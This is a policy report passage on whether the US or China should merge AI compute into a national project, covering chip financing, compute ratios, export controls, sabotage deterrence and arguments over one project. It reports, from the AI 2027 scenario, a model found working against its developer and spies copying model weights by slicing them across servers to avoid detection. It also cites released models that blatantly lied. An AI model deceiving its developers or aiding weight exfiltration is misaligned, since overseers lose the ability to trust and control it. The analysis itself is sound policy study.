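This report has so far assumed that the stock of AI chips grows at the same rate with or without a state project. That may be wrong, because most of the money for new chips comes from commercial revenue and from investors who expect a profit. Customers pay developers, who pay cloud companies, which order the chips, and investors advance money at each stage. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company's compute spending was set to double in the second quarter.

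A project could break this chain by taking the chips that serve paying customers. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that AI infrastructure revenue from running finished models will grow from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, much faster than revenue from training. If the project used those chips for research instead, it would remove the revenue that S&P Global expects to grow most.

Fear of seizure alone could also discourage investment. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion and expects it to earn $12 billion in today's money, but sees a 30% chance that the state will take it. The company would still build if it expected the state to pay the full $12 billion in compensation. But if it expected only $5 billion, the data centre's expected value would be 0.7 × $12 billion + 0.3 × $5 billion = $9.9 billion, which is less than it costs to build, so the company would not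 build it.

Tenants, who may receive nothing, would have the same worry and be reluctant to sign the multi-year contracts that cloud companies now want before buying chips. Companies could also keep investing but build abroad, which would maintain the world's output but slow the growth of the country's stock. In AI 2027, the American president's advisers make a version of this argument when they tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

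### How far output would have to fall

A project can still come out ahead if output shrinks. Suppose the leading firm would have received 25% of new chips, and the project receives 80% of whatever now arrives. If output falls by a fraction f, the two are equal when:

0.8 × (1 − f) = 0.25, so f = 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.8 = 0.69

Output therefore has to fall by more than about 69% before the project gets fewer new chips than the firm would have. This threshold is lower if the firm would have got a larger share of new chips. China's four largest internet companies each hold about 19% of the country's compute on average, and if one of them would have got that share of new chips, the threshold is 77%. If an American leader was on course for half of all new chips, the threshold is 38%. The faster OpenAI and Anthropic outgrow the rest of the industry, the smaller the loss of output that would leave a project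 with fewer new chips than the leading firm would have got.

The installed chips also help protect the project against a fall in chip output. A firm that started with 15% of the stock and got 25% of a normal year's additions would end the year with chips equal to 46% of the starting stock. A project that seized half the stock would have 50% even if no new chips arrived. Over two years, though, output would have to stay above about a fifth of its normal level for the project to keep up with the firm.

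At the 69% threshold, other developers would receive 20% of the remaining 31%, or about 6% of planned output, instead of the 75% they would have had without the project. The project's leaders could consider their own supply adequate while the rest of the industry lost most of its supply.

### Would output really fall?

A 69% fall looks unlikely in the short run, because the makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold out and other buyers are waiting. If a nervous American company cancelled an order, the factories would probably sell the chips to someone else. The United States would lose those chips only if the new buyer was abroad and the US government did not step in.

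Wartime experience is also evidence against a collapse. Munitions output in the Second World War and aluminium capacity in the Korean War both grew rapidly under state control, but the government supported demand with its own money. It could do so again with purchase guarantees under the Defense Production Act. The mask order of 2020 is weaker evidence, because it mainly redirected existing goods and did not last long enough to affect decisions about new factories.

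The Pentagon's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026 was a small test of how investors react to state pressure on an AI company. Two months later, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to more than $30 billion, according to The Decoder, and it was signing large new deals with Amazon and Google. But the threat did not concern chips, and investors might react very differently to an order to seize a company's chips.

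The danger is greater over several years, because a company that starts a new chip factory needs to believe that somebody will still pay for the chips when it opens. That belief is already fragile. Asianet Newsable describes a sharp two-week fall in AI-related shares as investors questioned the returns on data centres, without any threat of seizure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, goes further and doubts that the companies can ever earn enough, since free models lag only a few months behind theirs. If private money ran out for that reason, a state project would be replacing investment that it had not driven away.

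### What it would cost to replace private buyers

The state could offset this feedback by buying the chips itself, but that would be expensive. The world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI equates to 3% of American GDP. If about 72% of that goes to the United States, in line with its share of the chips, replacing the American portion would cost $720 billion a year. That is 2.2% of GDP, nearly three times the Apollo programme's share at its peak. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and to match that growth the government would have to spend $1.2 trillion the following year.

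A partial gap would be much cheaper to fill. If private spending fell by 30%, the government would need about $216 billion a year, slightly less than an Apollo-sized budget. It could recover some of the money by letting the project sell services to the public. The government's cost would therefore depend largely on whether the project left enough commercial business for most private investors to keep buying.

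China's government would find it easier to take over. Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, and the state helps to finance the chip factories, so losing a few frightened buyers would hardly affect production. Graylin and colleagues found that text services earn little money inside China, and that DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on expected state support. Revenue matters less to expansion where customers pay for less of it, but it still matters for the developers that increasingly earn their income abroad.

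### A ban without a law

A government that took most of the country's compute could stop other developers from training frontier models without forbidding them to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this a "de-facto ban" and argues that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act seems to allow it. She adds that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

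A shortage of computing power can keep other developers from competing even if no rule stops them from training models, because their training runs would take too long. The American project described earlier could have trained one model on 1.1 million H100e in 90 days. A rival left with 100,000 H100e would need about 2.7 years for the same run. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be about 40 times larger by the time the rival finished, and its model would be badly out of date.

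A formal ban has to define what it forbids, and companies can challenge the definition in court. An allocation order can have the same effect, but the government can present it as a decision about defence supplies. Nobody would then have to argue publicly that having fewer frontier developers is safer, however strong that argument may be. Rivals could still argue that the order amounts to a requisition, but a start-up that never had any chips would find it hard to show that the government had taken something from it.

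Such a ban would also have gaps. It would do little to stop developers from adapting open models, which takes far fewer chips than training new ones. Better algorithms could let a small company match last year's best models with a fraction of the compute, and a company that rents from a foreign provider could train abroad. To close those gaps, the government would need to regulate training directly, and it would then have to defend an explicit ban after all.

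## How central control changes the balance between states

A government that would never starve its own developers of chips for the sake of safety might do so to keep up with a foreign rival. The argument that central control could upset the balance between states has three premises:

1. The compute of each state's largest project matters more than its national total.
2. The weaker state can gather its chips into one project sooner than the stronger state can.
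3. The stronger state will not do the same in time.

If all three hold, a state with far fewer chips could nearly catch up without making or importing a single new one.

### A two-state example

Dean forecast what share of the world's AI compute each developer would use at the end of 2027. He gave OpenAI, his assumed leader, 20%, Google 16%, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%. Chinese developers together have 12%, and Dean expects China to have united them by then. To see what uniting them adds, suppose instead that three separate Chinese developers had 4% each. The number three is a guess, but Kokotajlo and Lifland count DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others as strong separate projects.

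The largest American project then compares with the largest Chinese one as follows:

- If neither state consolidates, 20 ÷ 4 = 5 to 1.
- If only China does, 20 ÷ 12 = 1.7 to 1.
- If both do, 65 ÷ 12 = 5.4 to 1.
- If only the United States does, 65 ÷ 4 = 16 to 1.

China gains a lot if it centralizes its compute and the United States does not. The American leader's compute advantage over the largest Chinese project shrinks from 5:1 to 1.7:1. Dean puts growth in the leading company's compute at 3.4-fold a year, so the Chinese project's lag in compute falls from 16 months to five. Even if the United States never responds, the merged Chinese project has only 60% of OpenAI's compute. To catch up, it would also need better algorithms, a stolen model or more chips.

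When both states consolidate, the ratio ends up almost where it began, because:

new ratio = old ratio × (American consolidation factor ÷ Chinese consolidation factor)

The American factor is 65 ÷ 20 = 3.25 and the Chinese factor is 3, so they nearly cancel. When both states consolidate, the one whose chips were more scattered gains relative to the other. With five equal Chinese developers, the American-to-Chinese ratio would fall from 8.3 to 5.4, and with two it would rise from 3.3 to 5.4.

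Dean's figure of 12% for xAI looks too high. He says elsewhere that the company will own 9% of the world's AI compute, and he does not explain the other 3 percentage points. Using 9% lowers the ratio after mutual consolidation to 5.2, which makes no important difference.

### The same example with current estimates

According to Epoch AI, the five leading American developers used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 1.74 million used by OpenAI. Nobody has published comparable figures for Chinese developers. If a tenth of the world's 16 million running H100e were in China, that was 1.6 million. If China's frontier developers used the same share of their country's chips as the American five did, 53%, they would have had 850,000 H100e, or about 280,000 each if there were three of equal size.

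The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add another million, by ChinaTalk's median estimate. The last column of the table assigns all of these to the same three developers, which overstates their share because some rented chips are used to serve ordinary customers.

| Who consolidates | Dean's forecast for late 2027 | End of 2025, chips in China only | End of 2025, with chips rented abroad |
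|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 5.0 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Only China | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Both states | 5.4 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Only the United States | 16 | 22 | 9.9 |

The current figures support much the same conclusion as the forecast, except that rented chips make a large difference. Renting alone cuts the ratio from 6.1 to 2.8. If a Chinese national project could also command every rented chip, it would be slightly larger than OpenAI was. But those chips are under foreign law, so they are the part of China's compute that Washington can most easily target.

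### Does the largest project matter most?

The case for counting the largest project is that AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors, and a developer's newest model is available first to its own staff. Chips that belong to a competitor in the same country don't contribute to this feedback loop. In AI 2027, the leading company builds AI agents that greatly speed up its own research. In Dean's forecast, by late 2027 that company spends 35% of its compute on research experiments, 22% on synthetic data, 20% on training and only 13% on outside users, down from 33% in 2024.

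Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a developer that competes with Chinese companies, also describes such a loop, in which more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the compute. But model capability is only one of the four fronts of competition the paper names. The others are how well a country adopts AI at home, how widely it distributes AI abroad, and whether it stays politically stable. The paper ranks capability first, but it also describes a future in which China gains ground with slightly worse models because its companies and armed forces put them to use faster.

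Adoption needs chips too, and they have to be spread across hospitals, factories and military units. Dean expects China to put 90% of its 13% of world compute into developing artificial general intelligence by late 2027, up from 40%. (Another passage of the same forecast implies a starting point of 20%.) All other Chinese uses would then have 1.3% of the world's compute, compared with 7.8% if development still took 40%. American users outside the five developers have 11%, so the American advantage in everything except frontier development would be about 8.5 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1.

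A weaker state that concentrates its chips in one project is betting on fast progress. If the project can turn that compute into a decisive lead within a year or two, the state can delay using the chips for factories and hospitals. If progress is slower, the state has given up years of economic and military use for a project that is still smaller than its rival's.

### Who can concentrate faster?

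Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that China's political system can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital with a unity that democracies seldom match. China also generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. This supports the idea that Beijing could decide on a national project quickly and power it.

Gathering the chips is slow even in the AI 2027 scenario, where China's leaders are determined to do it. They begin in mid-2026, have 40% of the country's AI compute in the Centralized Development Zone by February 2027, and reach 70% only at the end of that year. In reality, China's chips come from several makers and are spread across many small sites, which provinces and companies have their own reasons to keep.

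The American government would face more legal obstacles than the Chinese government, but its physical task would be easier. It could reach most of the country's AI compute through five companies and leave the chips where they are. China could probably decide faster, which would matter most if the American government spent a long time debating whether to act.

### The American response in AI 2027

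In AI 2027's main storyline, the United States waits well over a year. Its president first considers nationalising the leading company, OpenBrain, in February 2027, but decides against it. The scenario then splits into two endings. OpenBrain keeps racing in one, while in the other a committee of company and government officials slows it down after finding signs that its best model is working against the company.

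OpenBrain loses its lead because of that slowdown, and the government uses compute to help it regain the lead. In November 2027 the president negotiates with the heads of the trailing companies, who agree to what the scenario calls soft nationalisation in return for a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down their frontier work and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. The scenario describes this as a fivefold advantage over China, which is consistent with the Chinese project having 10%. Using Dean's figure of 12%, the advantage would be 4.2-fold.

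In AI 2027, OpenBrain's model speeds up AI research 200-fold by February 2028, and China's speeds it up 150-fold. About three months after the merger, a fivefold lead in compute has therefore made research only a third faster than China's. These numbers are invented, and AI 2027 stresses that it describes both endings as forecasts, not recommendations. Still, the scenario gives compute great weight, and even so the merger does not settle the race at once.

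The scenario also gives a reason the stronger state might respond late. Nobody in Washington wants to disrupt the leading company while it is ahead. Officials accept the disruption only after the lead is gone, and by then China has had its merged project for more than a year.

### Export controls at the end of 2026

A stronger state can also respond to a rival's consolidation of computing power by reducing how much the rival has available. American export controls do this, and the United States loosened and then tightened them within a single year.

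The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, loosened them in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive, and exporters may not divert factory capacity from American users to make them. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could import up to 500,000, which would add a quarter to its stock at the end of 2025. Chinese regulators' reluctance has so far kept imports far below that level.

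The tightening concerns rented chips. When Anthropic published its paper in May, it could still say that export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A new rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works:

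- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives, or will give, companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of chip speed.
- The limit applies to linked data centres as if they were one, and to access through an intermediary.
- It reaches chips already installed. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, which is until 17 February 2027.
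- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the operator files a notice.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so it covers any cluster that could matter to a frontier developer.

The rule also requires export licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters already needed licences for roughly 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can skip this country licence if they report their shipments every month. But an American company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance would still need permission to continue, unless the cluster is used only for recommendations.

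The rule's effect on the balance depends on how many licences the government grants, which officials will decide case by case. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If a third of China's 12% in the two-state example came from remote access and China lost it, 8% would remain. A Chinese project would then face a ratio of 2.5 to 1 if China alone consolidated, and 8.1 to 1 if both states did.

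Smuggling narrows the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of the chips inside China by the end of 2025. Without them, the ratio of American computing power to computing power inside China would have been about one and a half times as high. A strict rule on renting would also make smuggling more attractive, since a Chinese developer that lost its rented cluster in Johor, Malaysia, would still need chips.

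### Theft and pressure on Taiwan

A state that steals a finished model does not need the compute that went into training it. In AI 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights (the internal numbers) of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in under two hours. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the file from each, slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump in network traffic.

By Dean's figures, such a theft would save China about ten months of computing at its central site. He estimates that training Agent-2 takes about 1.9 million H100e for 11 months, and the site has just over 2 million H100e in total at that point. China would still need chips to run the stolen model and more chips to improve it. Theft can therefore cancel a rival's head start, but a rival with more compute begins to rebuild its lead at once. Training a model on answers collected from another model's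 public interface gives a weaker version of the same benefit. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Pressure on Taiwan would hold back the United States, the stronger state, because nearly all of its new chips come from there. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million H100e and China had 2 million. If deliveries from Taiwan had stopped then, and China had kept adding Huawei's planned 880,000 a year while the United States added nothing, the ratio of national totals would have fallen from 7.2 to 5.0 after one year and 3.8 after two. China would have needed 14 years to catch up through production alone, or less as old American chips wore out. Huawei might not sustain even that output once its stockpile of foreign memory runs out. A blockade would mainly stop the American lead from growing, and it would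 risk war. In AI 2027, Chinese officials discuss both a blockade and an invasion, but China does neither in the scenario.

### What a rival can see

States choose among these responses without knowing much about each other's projects. Satellite images show large data centres and, as at Horinger, roughly how much power they use. Trade records and chip makers' sales give a rough total of the chips in a country, but none of these sources shows whose work the chips are used for.

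Judging consolidation depends on knowing how much of a country's compute goes to a single project, which a chip count doesn't show. In the two-state example, the same buildings and chips could produce a ratio of 5 to 1 or 1.7 to 1. An American analyst who could count every chip in China might still be wrong about the size of its largest project by a factor of three. A Chinese analyst could be wrong about the largest American project by a factor of 3.25, although American law makes secrecy harder, because an order that took most of a company's chips would probably end up in court and Congress would have to vote on the money.

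Each side then has a reason to prepare for the worst. If Washington merges its developers because it wrongly suspects that China has merged its own, the ratio goes from 5:1 to 16:1, and Beijing gains a strong motive to carry out the merger Washington feared. This can happen even if neither government wants a race. Spies could prevent some mistakes, since staff lists and computing schedules reveal more than the rooftops of data centers do, but a government might not believe a reassuring report from a source it cannot check.

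Rules made for other purposes may help Washington a little in tracking Chinese companies' chips. Operators abroad now have to keep records of who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington will learn more from such records about chips in Southeast Asia than about those in Inner Mongolia.

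### Sabotage and deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence based on sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole dominance in AI would disable the rival's project, with cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres if necessary. If both sides expect this, neither should try to gain such dominance.

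Critics, including analysts at the think tank RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a training run that crosses a dangerous line looks like any other from the outside. Sabotage may delay the rival by only weeks. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Central control makes the theory both more and less plausible. A single large site is an easy target for missiles, but its owners can guard it against hackers better than they could guard a hundred ordinary sites. In AI 2027, the American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project after the theft of Agent-2, but they do no serious immediate damage because the site no longer has outside connections. A year later, with much better AI, American attacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. If that is equivalent to losing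 40% of the project's compute, the ratio with only China consolidated would rise from 1.7 to 2.8. Some of OpenBrain's researchers and executives argue in the scenario that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably take physical strikes, which seem extreme and unlikely.

Data centres are vulnerable to such strikes. In March 2026 Iran hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But the strikes were part of a war, so we cannot infer from them whether a peacetime threat against a nuclear power would be credible.

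### Agreements that survive some cheating

Two states could instead agree to limit their projects, if each could verify that the other was complying. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss several ways to do this, and their account implies that the agreement that looks safest is also the most fragile.

The simplest agreement is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a registered machine is not running, but they cannot confirm that no unregistered machines exist. If China kept a tenth of its 12% share of the world's compute running in hidden sites and the United States complied fully, China would have the largest project in the world, with 1.2% of the compute that existed before the shutdown. In the scenario, each side would probably assume that the other had hidden some chips.

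Under another kind of agreement, each state keeps a large project and registers its advanced chips with the other. Tamper-resistant hardware beside each chip reports whether that chip is being used for forbidden work. The same hidden 1.2% would then compete with a monitored project that had, say, 50%, or more than 40 times as much, so cheating on that scale would hardly be worthwhile. But each government would have to let a foreign rival help design equipment for its most important data centres and send inspectors into them.

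In the scenario, engineers on both sides think this could work, but the politicians at first do nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires location tracking in all chips. A treaty follows seven months later, negotiated by AI systems far more capable than any person.

### Host countries and allies

A chip in Johor can have an American owner, a Chinese user and a Malaysian landlord. All three governments have some power over it, but the new American rule strengthens only the US government. It can now stop foreign data centres from serving a class of customers, but it still cannot tell the owner who should use the chips instead.

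Host countries also have some leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare them with oil exporters. A country with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, and it can tax and inspect any compute on its soil. They also warn countries that depend on foreign compute that a provider may cut them off in a crisis or redirect scarce capacity to its own priorities, which would include a national project.

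The value of a location can change quickly, as it has in the Gulf. The same analysis ranks the United Arab Emirates first among ten countries for building AI data centres because projects there move fastest, but that ranking does not account for the war. After fighting broke out, insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war damage cost $5 million by one estimate, 19 times as much as before. If the war delays projects by six months and raises building and insurance costs, the country would fall slightly behind the United States, and a longer war would put it sixth. An American project that relied on chips there would have shielded part of its compute from political opposition at home but exposed it to Iranian drones.

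Other allies have less to lose today because they have little compute. Europe's major known AI data centres together appear to contain less than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large known clusters in operation. An American project would instead take their future supply. If Washington used priority orders to claim the roughly 18% of new AI compute that goes to countries other than the United States and China, the United States would gain only about two months of growth, while these countries would receive no new chips.

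It would be a poor bargain, because the project depends on several of these countries. Taiwan makes its chips, South Korea makes its memory, and the Netherlands makes machines that the chip factories need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for the opposite policy, a loose coalition in which democracies build data centres in one another's countries and share the supply chain. On Dean's figures for national shares of compute, adding every country except China to the American side would raise the ratio of its total to China's only from 5.8 to 6.7. The allies would mainly contribute electricity, sites and components.

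### How much a lead in compute is worth

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. To reach the better version, the company wants tighter controls on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, measures against copying models through public interfaces, and government help with exporting American AI.

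All of these measures would also help Anthropic's business, because it sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones and says that Chinese developers copy its products. Its paper still contains evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as statements by Chinese executives that a shortage of chips holds them back. The paper also cites a study which found that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows fourfold a year, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of 21 months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is at least arithmetically reasonable.

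Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that sells no AI models, also want democracies to stay ahead. They put more weight on building quickly than on denying chips to China. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the countries they compare, so they see slow permits and grid connections as the main threat to its lead. Neither paper proposes a single national project, and both treat the lead as something several companies or countries can share.

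Sceptics point out that China trails America by much less in models than in chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 6.1 times the compute of the assumed Chinese developer, counting only chips in China. If compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinese developer should be 16 months behind, but Anthropic describes the American lead in models only as "at least several months". Some observers conclude that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more inventive, which fits Graylin and colleagues' description of a managed shortage. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it, and that Chinese developers keep up by renting chips and copying models.

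The figures for rented chips lend the company some support. With those chips included, the ratio is 2.8 and the expected lag is nine months, which is much closer to the observed lag. The new American rule will test both explanations in 2027. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented clusters and the gap between the best models widens, compute was causing the gap. If the gap stays at a few months, even a merger of every American developer might gain much less time than the ratio of chips implies.

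## Arguments for and against one national project

The United States could gain about a year of compute growth by merging its AI developers, though China might respond with a merger of its own. These estimates don't show whether the US government will create a single project or whether it should. Writers often treat these as one question, partly because the best-known prediction of a national project also reads like an argument for one.

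### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The argument has four steps:

1. Rising investment soon produces AGI, and then superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).
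2. Superintelligence decides military competition, so that even a lead of months could be decisive.
3. Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons, convince scientists, executives and officials that this is about to happen.
4. The government concludes that start-ups cannot guard or control such a technology, and steps in.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than literal nationalisation. In his scenario, the developers merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government would then have central control of a great deal of compute without owning most of it.

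He expects officials to act late and then very fast, as they did in the 2020 pandemic. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research at first, and the full effort began in December 1941. If slow starts are normal, official inaction today is weak evidence against the prediction. At the end of 2026, officials are in closer contact with the AI companies than before, but the companies still decide who uses their chips.

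Aschenbrenner says the project is inevitable but not necessarily good, and calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". Yet most of the chapter explains why the country needs one. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such writing helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. The objection has some force because the prediction depends on what officials come to believe, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

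### Is a national project inevitable?

Maxwell Tabarrok accepted that AI investment would soar and produce AGI, and that armies would need it, but denied that a Manhattan Project follows. He argued that the same premises fit electricity, steel, explosives and the internet, none of which led to such a project. Nuclear weapons are the exception, but for a B-2 bomber, which depends on electricity and jet engines, the government keeps only the last few steps of production secret and buys the rest from an open industry.

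In his view AI is more like electricity, because a model needs other software and information before it is useful for a secret purpose. He cites an example from Aschenbrenner's own essay, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, but 14% to 23% with the extra software in Devin, a programming tool. If the same holds for military uses, the government can protect its own additions and leave the models and data centres in private hands.

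One reader replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a step that is hard to copy, because a training cluster might cost $100 billion. A spy who steals the finished weights can skip that step. This is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but a weaker reason to take over the data centres that serve banks and hospitals. In their dispute of February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic behaved much as Tabarrok would expect, as a customer and a supplier who disagreed about terms, although the Pentagon, unlike most customers, could threaten its supplier with the Defense Production Act.

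*Should there be just one western AGI project?*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed public analysis of the question. The research organisation Forethought published it in December 2024. Davidson and Hadshar mostly use "western" to mean American. They define centralising as merging all the developers or shutting down all but the leader, and they reject three arguments that centralisation is inevitable.

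The first argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Davidson and Hadshar reply that two can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training one model. If a leading model costs $50 billion to train and the market for it is worth $120 billion, two developers that split the market would each take in $60 billion and cover their costs. But a commenter pointed out that competition also lowers prices. If lower prices shrank the market to $90 billion, each developer would take in $45 billion, which is less than the training cost.

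Another argument for a single project is that the leading company will automate its own research and pull away from everyone else. Opponents suggest that the government could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, where effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. If compute alone grows fourfold a year, those models would be about 20 months behind the best one, and better algorithms would shorten that gap. Opponents agree that the government will want to be heavily involved for national security reasons, but say it could use contracts and partnerships with several companies.

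### Racing at home and abroad

Developers that fear being overtaken have a reason to neglect safety. Merging them into one national project would remove most of this pressure within the country, although teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar expect the benefit to be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. But competition also encourages companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

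A merger could also give the country a longer lead over China, which it could use to pause AI development. Some think the best time to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research is most valuable. One project is easier to pause than six because fewer people have to agree. A commenter added that a single project's staff could stop to investigate a warning sign, such as a model that seems to be deceiving them, without worrying about a domestic rival.

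But a merger would extend the US lead only if China did not follow, because mergers in both countries would leave the compute ratio almost unchanged. Davidson and Hadshar expect an American merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal models. The US-China Commission proposed a project founded to beat China, and such a project would also be politically hard to stop.

### One bad project or one good one

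Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the essay with a different argument for fewer projects. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

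Scher thinks one bad project could be catastrophic even if the others are good, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. Someone, apparently Davidson, replied that one good project could rescue the rest. It could share a way of aligning AI, prove by experiment that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that a careful company can still make money.

Suppose each of five projects has a 40% chance of solving alignment, again independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five do is only 1%. Whether five projects are safer than one therefore depends on whether one success is enough or all five must succeed. The reply's author expected one good project to be enough for the next few years, but thought every project might have to succeed once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

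Scher doubted that companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors. He later became somewhat more pessimistic because several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers, including him, had used them anyway. The essay's author agreed, though he did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one or six.

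### Is one project easier to protect?

Aschenbrenner thinks security is almost enough to justify a government project, because he doubts that any private company can withstand Chinese espionage alone. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but it is hard to say whether he was right, because a successful thief would keep the theft secret.

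Having several projects gives a thief more chances to succeed. In an example from Scher, a spy has a 50% chance of stealing from a single central project. If there are three projects and the spy, dividing effort among them, has a 33% chance against each, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. Each of the three would have to limit its risk to about 21% to keep the overall risk at 50%. Scher assumes that the three have equally good models. A theft from the least secure company matters less if that company is also far behind.

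Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project would be harder to steal from, but think it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Critics objected that China's incentive to steal a model depends on how good it is, not on who owns it. Hadshar replied that a national project would signal that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States means to dominate, which would give China reason to invest more in theft. The security benefit may therefore be larger against terrorists and small states, which would find the better defences too hard to breach.

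The government might also protect several projects at once. The think tank RAND grades AI security from 1 to 5, and the top two levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. In the discussion of the essay, one of its authors expected that the government could bring two to five projects to level 4, and perhaps level 5.

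A single project would still spread its chips over many data centres, and each one that used the model would need a copy of the weights. The project could also need more people. In Hadshar's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, any of whom might be a spy.

Merging a nation's AI computing power into one project would not make the equipment safer, because a government that took over installed chips would also take over any backdoors hidden in them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from today's supply chains could have Chinese backdoors in its data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

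### A head start and a slower pace

Pooling compute would speed up a project at the start, but weak management could slow it down every year afterwards. Commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke said that thousands of small decisions affect progress, from hiring to fixing failed training runs. He expected a single project to handle these decisions less well than the best of several competing companies would, and guessed that a merger today would slow AI down. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said that a large enough gain in compute could change her mind.

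If the merger puts the project one year ahead but poor management makes it 25% slower than the best company would have been, the lead lasts four years. If the project is half as fast, the lead lasts two. A government can therefore tolerate a lot of bureaucracy if it expects AGI within two years, but not if it expects AGI in ten.

In a debate about fusion power, some argued that supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, won most government funding for about half a century and left little for the alternatives. A critic answered that fusion had stalled for lack of better magnets and electronics, so central funding may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it. The first group replied that many new fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which someone could have tested earlier.

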